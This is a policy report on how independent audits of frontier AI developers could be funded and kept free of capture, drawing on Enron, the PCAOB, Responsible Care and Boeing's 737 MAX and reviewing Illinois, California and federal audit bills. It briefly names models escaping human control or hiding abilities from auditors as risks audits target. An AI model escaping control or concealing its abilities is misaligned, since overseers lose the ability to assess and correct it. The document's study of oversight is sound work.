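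*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as evidence that financial dependence undermines oversight. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded large numbers of documents about Enron that autumn, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its employees.

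Andersen as a whole stood to lose far more than it could gain by hiding Enron's problems, since Enron's fees made up less than 1 per cent of the about $9 billion the firm earned each year. But Enron was a major client for the Houston partners who handled the account, and losing it could have damaged their careers. So even when a large auditor has good reasons to be honest, the people running an audit may have reasons to hide a client's problems.

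Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another of Andersen's clients, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which lowers F. It made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, which should lower q, since managers can no longer simply dismiss an auditor who embarrasses them. It also required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

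The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI. The Board reviews samples of each audit firm's work and can penalize firms that break the rules, which raises both d and P. In 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Board often chooses risky audits, so the rate for all audits was probably lower, but regular inspection had not solved the problem.

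Under this system, companies still pay their own auditors, and the levy funds only the PCAOB. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, the 2026 levy is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and stockbrokers and securities dealers pay the rest. No single company contributes enough to have much influence, and companies have to pay whether or not they like what the inspectors find.

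### Political control of the PCAOB's budget

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its board and must approve its budget and levy. In July 2025, PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins, and the SEC later installed a new chair and board members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that some politicians thought the changes conflicted with the PCAOB's duty to protect investors.

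The PCAOB also survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). For 2026 it cut its workforce and roughly halved board members' pay. The SEC approved its budget of $362.1 million in January (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). The levy, which was $375.9 million in 2025, fell by more than the budget did. Atkins said the levy worked like a tax on public companies and called the SEC's oversight a "crucial check" on the PCAOB's authority (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026).

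In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027 and a strategic plan through 2030 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

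A levy that protects an overseer from the companies can leave it exposed to political pressure. Elected governments have good reasons to control a compulsory charge, and a smaller budget does not prove that inspections have weakened. The assessment that funds the Mechanical Licensing Collective is less exposed because it rises each year by a formula. An AI levy could use a similar formula, fixed for several years at a time, so that a government that disliked a report could not cut the auditor's funding a few months later.

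### How AI evaluators are funded now

Donors fund METR, which received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a programme that gathers large gifts for nonprofits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, when Kahn reported on its launch. Its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives.

Other evaluators are businesses. Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The British government funds the AI Security Institute, whose predecessor started with £100 million in 2023.

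Donor-funded evaluators such as METR don't depend on fees from developers, but they still need developers to give them access. Their F in the inequality is therefore mostly the value of future access.

Free computing credits are also valuable. Some are part of access, because an evaluator cannot test a model without running it, and a company could keep critics away by charging a high price. But credits can also cover work the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack $400,000 worth of credits, an amount that would have covered the salaries of several researchers for a year at many nonprofits.

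Credits put less pressure on an evaluator if the company commits the full amount before the work starts and cannot withdraw what is left after seeing a draft. The company should also offer the same terms to every qualified evaluator. Otherwise, even without giving anyone cash, it could favor friendly evaluators with generous credits and make its critics pay.

### The options for AI audits

| Who pays | Who would choose the auditor | What could go wrong |
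|---|---|---|
| The audited company, with safeguards | Its independent directors | The auditor softens its findings in the hope of further work |
| A pooled fund of voluntary contributions | The fund's managers | Developers stop contributing or gain control of the fund |
| A compulsory levy | A body named in law | Politicians cut the budget or replace the people in charge |
| Donors | The evaluator offers its services, and the company accepts or refuses | The money runs out, or donors favour evaluators who share their views |
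| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer ignores losses it would not have to cover |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | Ministers put pressure on the agency, or it cannot match private salaries |

Having the audited company pay is the quickest option because it needs no new institution. The first audits under the White House pledge will probably be paid for this way. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

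A developer could make the arrangement safer by signing a three-year contract with a fixed fee and no right to end it early because of an unwelcome finding. The auditor would be secure for three years but might become more lenient as renewal approached. If the contract could not be renewed, the auditor would have no future fees from that client to protect, and F would be close to zero. But each new auditor would have to spend months learning how the company worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

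Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, which is similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so no company could hire its own.

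An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the first contributors together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund it already supports.

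The contributions would be large enough to pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so checking six developers every year would cost at least $6 million, and repeating a fifth of the work might add $1.2 million. A single contribution at the lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's range would cover both. Finding enough qualified people would be much harder than finding the money.

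Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, however. Some frontier developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent generally does not count as capital spending. They could pay far less than a rival that owns its data centres, even if both trained equally dangerous models. A charge based on the computing power used in training would be fairer, although someone would have to verify the companies' figures.

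The fund's other weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A developer that received a harsh report could leave, and the managers would know this when they chose its next assessor. If the largest contributor supplied half of the money, its threat to leave would put more pressure on the managers than a single client's threat of dismissal puts on an auditor. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, as long as companies could not reduce their payments by refusing an audit. But it would require legislation, and developers outside the country might not have to pay.

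Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole system, though they would accept donations to the fund. Donors can still be useful where nobody else has a reason to pay, for example in developing new tests or investigating a risk that developers dismiss. Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will lower premiums for companies that pass credible assessments. They recognize that this would depend on laws making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, and that AI disasters could affect many countries at once.

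Taxpayers could fund audits entirely. This makes sense for work that needs classified knowledge, but is harder to justify for routine inspections of some of the world's richest companies. Many governments charge banks and drug manufacturers for their own supervision, and could do the same with AI developers.

Someone independent of the developer should choose the auditor, no matter who pays. Fully random assignment would be difficult now because few organizations are qualified, and some of them specialize in a single danger, such as biological weapons. An independent body could instead draw at random from a short list of auditors with the right skills and no recent ties to the company. Frontier developers could agree to this now and pay the fee in advance, without waiting for a legislature to create a levy.

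## How do overseers come to serve the companies they oversee?

An overseer can begin to favor the companies it oversees even if they pay it nothing. Companies organize more easily than the public does. They know more about their products than anyone else and employ most of the people who understand them. An inspector who works beside a company's engineers every day may also come to see the product as they do.

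### Small groups and large ones

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that this regulation works mainly for their benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, American railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

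Stigler's explanation was that small losses are not worth fighting. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves six companies $50 million each and costs 300 million people $2 each. The public loses $600 million so the companies can gain $300 million. But nobody will spend a day studying the rule to save $2, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

Pooling the effort is also difficult. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained that every member of a large group benefits from a better rule whether or not they helped to win it, so self-interested members leave the work to others. Olson thought large groups would act only if they could compel their members or offer a separate reward for taking part. A small group has a better chance because a single member may gain enough to make acting worthwhile.

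The public does sometimes win. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite research by Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers organize more readily than Olson's theory predicts. News coverage also helps. After reports about contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections. But an AI overseer would do most of its work in years without a disaster, when few people are paying attention.

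Stigler was mainly concerned with companies that use regulation to keep out competitors, as the steel producers did when they packed a standards vote. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think companies now more often try to weaken the rules that apply to them, and call this corrosive capture. This is the more likely danger for an AI auditor, although a large developer might welcome expensive audits that smaller rivals could not afford.

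### Knowledge, careers and outlook

An overseer often has to ask the company how its product works. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, argues that in a field as complex as finance, even a regulator devoted to the public may make decisions that favour the industry because it depends on the industry for information. To solve this problem, regulators would need enough expertise to question what companies told them, not just more honesty.

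The prospect of a job at a company can make an overseer more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, presumably because toughness showed their skill. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. An AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer's safety team might likewise try to impress the developer by finding flaws, or try to avoid embarrassing it.

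Some overseers adopt a company's outlook without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Regulators come to believe they serve the public best by doing what the industry wants. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, examined why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed dangers at the banks it supervised before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred to the banks and that people were afraid to speak up. One said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

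### When is it capture?

Carpenter and Moss complain that people allege capture after almost any regulatory failure, often with little evidence. If a son argues bitterly with his father a few days before someone murders the father, they write, the police have reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him. Anyone who alleges capture should meet three tests:

- Say what the public interest required, in terms that others could challenge.
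- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

The well-known allegation that radio stations got the Federal Radio Commission to keep out their competitors fails these tests. In 1927 the new commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers assumed that existing stations had arranged this. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the records and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to do so, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected reception.

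This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of capture because it requires intent. If an audit team slowly adopted a developer's outlook, Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if the developer had set out to cause the change. The public would get a misleading report either way, so it would be reckless to wait for proof of intent before adopting precautions, even though it is fair to demand that proof before accusing an overseer of capture.

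Capture also varies in degree. Let B be the benefit of honest oversight, K its cost, and C the benefit lost to capture. In a simplified version of Moss and Carpenter's formula, the public still gains as long as

B − K − C > 0

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the public still gains from the oversight and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose honest AI audits would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and cost $1 billion. If captured auditors missed problems that caused $4 billion of that harm, the public would still gain $5 billion, so it would make more sense to repair the system than to abolish it. Capture would be strong if the losses it caused exceeded $9 billion, which could happen if favourable reports persuaded customers to trust dangerous models they would otherwise have avoided. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

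### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created an overseer that it controlled from the start. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

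The codes specified what procedures companies should have but set no limits on pollution. Each company graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none for this in the first decade.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used emissions reports that federal law required factories to file to test whether members of Responsible Care polluted less. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of product.

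Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their sectors. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after the programme began, non-members improved faster than before while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had brought no improvement than that it had made its members worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

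They suggested that membership could hide dirty companies by making them look the same as clean ones to outsiders. The association could also protect its members' reputations by improving public opinion of the industry without reducing its pollution.

Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, fit this explanation. They found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that the programme greatly reduced their accidents. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and put it in the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Self-regulation may therefore work better for dangers that also threaten the company.

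The industry tightened the programme. Responding to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. From 2005, members had to have independent auditors certify their management systems. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King discusses the research, a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

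The data in these studies end before certification began, so they don't show whether it reduced pollution. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company with sound procedures could earn a certificate and still do a lot of harm. King and Lenox had called for stronger oversight, in which "informed outsiders" could investigate each company's actual performance and impose penalties.

### Boeing's delegated certification

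Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the FAA must certify that the design is safe. The agency has long lacked the staff to check everything itself. Good Morning America explained that it delegates part of the work to manufacturers under a programme Congress mandated. Some Boeing employees therefore made safety decisions for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

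The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered the software and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

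Investigators disagreed about how far the FAA's failure amounted to capture. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over an 18-month investigation, they collected about 600,000 pages of records and received information from many whistleblowers.

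The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did delegated work for the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest. The committee also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

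The Transportation Department's inspector general gave more weight to confusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). He found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old aircraft model. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also doubted that the FAA could reliably spot serious problems in Boeing's delegated unit. The agency accepted all 14 of his recommendations. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

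FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a committee of outside experts wanted improvements to the FAA's delegation system but considered it effective and warned against dismantling it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Two Boeing technical pilots also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in January 2021. The FAA failed by believing them, but that does not necessarily mean it was serving Boeing. The evidence of capture is stronger where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Both problems were worse because the agency had delegated work that would have taught its staff what to ask.

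AI companies already run most of the safety tests on their own models, so an AI overseer would face a similar choice. It could accept some of that work if it kept enough experts to identify the most important tests and repeat them. It would also need to protect the company's testers from their managers. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people in delegated units and made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with them.

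### The same people on both sides

The first AI evaluators came largely from AI companies, because few other people had worked with advanced models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the organization from which METR grew, had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano became head of safety at the American government's AI institute in 2024. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the tension between being close to the industry and being independent of it. Brundage was a senior adviser at OpenAI before he founded AVERI.

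Overseers who used to work at a company know where it keeps its records and which questions its staff would prefer to avoid, but they may also have friends there or own shares in it. Overseers also take jobs at the companies they oversee, and an evaluator in METR's work on Anthropic was discussing a job at the company. A developer that regularly hired the best evaluators could weaken its overseers without intending to.

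Sharing an outlook with developers could affect what evaluators look for. Many evaluators belong to the same professional community as the developers' safety teams and worry about the same dangers, such as biological weapons and models that escape human control. They may examine those dangers rigorously but be slower to notice others, such as harm to children or workers. They may also accept too readily that a company should build a more powerful model as long as it takes precautions.

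AI developers have more leverage over their overseers than Boeing had over the FAA, because Boeing could not legally sell an aircraft without the FAA's certificate. Developers do not even need to threaten to withdraw access, since METR and the Hugging Face investigators have both admitted that concern about losing it affected some of what they published.

Those admissions are evidence of a small shift towards the companies, but not evidence that a developer deliberately caused it. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. The public record therefore does not meet the standard Carpenter and Moss set for capture, but it does show that evaluators face the kinds of pressure that have weakened other overseers.

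### Remedies and their cost in expertise

American law requires a one-year cooling-off period before members of an audit team can take a senior financial job at a company they audited. The study of patent examiners supports such rules, but the study of SEC lawyers suggests that a broad ban could drive away ambitious people who would have been tough enforcers. A long wait is especially harmful in AI, where a researcher's knowledge can go out of date within months. An AI overseer could bar new recruits from auditing their former employer for two years but let them audit other developers immediately. It could also impose a paid waiting period on staff who leave to join a company they audited, and require staff to disclose job talks as soon as the talks begin.

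An overseer could give board seats to affected groups, such as patients, workers or authors, who could object when its managers grew too close to developers. Moss and Carpenter discuss work by Daniel Schwarcz, who found that consumer representatives are most effective when they share a clear purpose and have public legitimacy and expertise. A few seats are not enough if other board members can always outvote these representatives, as publishers can outvote songwriters at the Mechanical Licensing Collective. The representatives would not need to be AI researchers, because they would not carry out the audits, but they would need their own technical advisers to avoid relying on the managers they were supposed to check.

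Returning factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations, which suggests that familiarity makes auditors more lenient or less alert. But newcomers miss things too. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years after a company hired an audit firm, and found no increase in long relationships. An AI overseer could rotate its staff by replacing a third of each team every year, so that each team always had both new members and people who knew the company.

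A company would find it harder to win over several independent teams than one. But McCarty's work suggests that splitting scarce experts among several bodies could leave each body more dependent on the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack a particular skill could subcontract work or form a consortium. Rechecking only part of an audit, as in Gujarat, would take far fewer experts than a complete second audit.

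King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care program only because federal law had made factories' emissions public. If the trade association had held the only data, its claims of progress would have been much harder to challenge. AI auditors could publish their criteria, their reasoning and a list of the evidence they requested but did not receive. They could also release old test questions once they had replaced them. Publishing all this would take some of the experts' time but would not exclude anyone from the work.

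**Protection for dissenting staff.** Employees often know about misconduct before any official does, and whistleblowers helped Congress to investigate Boeing. A 2010 study of 216 alleged corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had brought 17 per cent of them to light, compared with 7 per cent for the SEC. An AI overseer needs to protect its own staff when they dissent, because a manager who wants to preserve access to a company may soften a colleague's finding. It could let any member of an audit team attach a dissent to the report and appeal to a board member if a manager tried to remove it. Kwak proposes going further by giving some officials the permanent job of arguing against the prevailing view. Such rules would probably help an overseer keep experts who might otherwise resign in frustration, but it would need a secure way to handle dissents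 that contained a company's secrets.

**Separate careers.** Most of these measures would be easier to adopt if fewer AI experts depended on developers for work. McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields create training and career paths outside the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that American public health agencies with strong in-house scientific expertise had been more independent than the agency that regulates gun dealers, although the agencies also differed in other ways. For AI, this would mean training auditors at universities and government laboratories and paying them enough to stay. Training them would take years, so the first auditors would have to come mostly from the companies they audit.

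## What do the new audit laws and the White House accord require?

Legislators are writing audit rules before there is a supply of independent auditors. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California has written rules for the auditors. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor. The European Union's code of practice already commits the developers that signed it to bring in outside evaluators, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

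Illinois mainly requires auditors to check whether a company kept its own promises. The bill in Congress would also require them to assess whether those promises would keep people safe, which is harder.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois took most of the Act from earlier laws in California and New York, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that neither of those laws requires an audit.

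From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the dangers of models that only the company's staff use.

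| Question | Illinois |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| What may the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, under security rules that the developer sets |
| Whom does the auditor tell? | The developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send the redacted report to the state |
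| Who checks the auditor? | No one. The Act does not require a licence or registration |

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor can check that the company ran the tests and that someone senior read the results, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were hard enough. Companies also set their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous ability. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with demanding promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives an ambitious auditor some room to go beyond checking whether the company kept its promises.

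*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. The Act itself requires the audit to cover only the section on frameworks and public statements. The duty to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor would not have to check whether a company had hidden an incident.

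The audited section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could use this rule to examine claims like the one about Anthropic's staff survey that METR found inaccurate. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but an auditor would still have to look at the evidence to decide whether a statement was reasonable.

The right of access is broad, but it covers "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding later. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack compared transcripts, which would have been very difficult to do from memory.

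Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or discussing a job with it, although the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest. The developer can also hire a different auditor every year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

The developer decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions, but the Act provides no procedure for challenging them. DLA Piper points out that state officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

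A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A company that skipped its first audit might pay no more than an AAL-2 audit would have cost, although it would also get some bad publicity. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public might not see the first report until 2029.

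Illinois will also charge each developer a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. This levy goes to the state's emergency management agency and does not pay for audits. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must pay its share and file a disclosure statement before it can develop or offer a frontier model in the state. The legislature could have used the levy to pay for auditors chosen by the agency.

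The Illinois Act may not survive in its present form. Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit requirement makes it more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. The Act also lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the agency finds that the rule's requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict as the Act's. For a developer that chooses this option, breaking the federal rule would also violate Illinois law.

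### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI models or their developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary.

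| Question | SB 813: designated IVOs | AB 1405: registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company |
| Who pays? | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The company may pay reasonable compensation |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to show, but the report must list important gaps |
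| Whom does the auditor tell? | The state and legislature receive a yearly report on the IVO's methods and funding | The company |
| Who checks the auditor? | A state agency, which can end the designation | The same agency, which can strike the auditor off the register |

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not limit the share of seats that companies can hold, although American standards bodies usually set such a limit for safety standards.

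A company might volunteer for an assessment because it expects to be sued one day. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a court may consider that the system was audited under a recognized standard. SB 813 makes such an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a careful company some benefit but not immunity, and the benefit may be too uncertain to persuade a company with something to hide.

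AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register and display their registration number in advertisements. Registration does not establish an auditor's competence, because auditors describe their own methods and standards. The agency publishes these descriptions with a notice that the state does not endorse them. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

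AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not examine a system that it helped to design or operate. A former employee of the company who worked on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Individual auditors may not seek a job at the company while they are auditing it. If AB 1405 had applied to METR's assessment, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time would have had to choose between those discussions and working on the assessment.

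The legislature weakened one of these rules before passing the bill. Earlier versions, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version allows an auditor to start discussing a job with the company on the day the audit work ends.

Licensed accountants do not have to meet the law's own independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards. Complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The exemption spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, and accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest. Their profession also requires competence, but its standards were not developed for judging whether a language model is hiding an ability. Large accounting firms could gain an early advantage over small technical evaluators,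 which have to set up new procedures.

AB 1405 also prohibits an audit firm from stopping its employees from telling the authorities that the firm has broken the law, or punishing them for doing so. Illinois's whistleblower rules protect a developer's employees who work on safety, but do not mention the auditor's employees.

Connecticut and Virginia are more tentative. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme. According to Wilson Sonsini, its new AI law, SB 5, also protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to provide anonymous reporting channels by January 2027. Virginia's SB 384 calls for state officials to evaluate whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have, so Virginia's answers to the five questions will depend on their findings.

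### The FRONTIER Act: an audit and an assessment

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set national rules for frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. It would require two kinds of outside scrutiny, and the largest companies would need both.

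| Question | Annual compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
| What does the outsider judge? | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
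| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | Presumably the developer, which hires the IVO |
| What may the outsider see? | All necessary records, staff and systems | The same, and the developer's security rules must be narrow |
| Whom does the outsider tell? | The developer, which publishes a redacted report | The government and the developer at the same time, and the developer publishes a redacted report |
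| Who checks the outsider? | No one. The auditor needs no licence | The Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence or order more assessments |

Both kinds apply only to companies that have trained a model above the same computing threshold as in Illinois. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it could cover a start-up that had spent billions on training but sold very little. The compliance audit is otherwise like the one in Illinois, but it gives auditors a clearer right to interview staff and examine systems. The government would also receive unredacted copies of what the company publishes.

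The IVO would have the much harder job of deciding whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the model would fail. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so two competent IVOs could examine the same evidence and disagree.

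The definition also requires the IVO to estimate a model's benefits. A developer knows more than an outsider about its products and customers, and has reason to be optimistic. An IVO that accepted a generous forecast could approve a model with weak safeguards, even if it had measured the risks correctly. The Commerce Department would need to set a common method for these estimates or ask IVOs to report the risks separately from the benefits.

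An IVO would report at least every six months. Its work would cover models that a company used only internally. After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State or federal officials who thought the company had redacted too much could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

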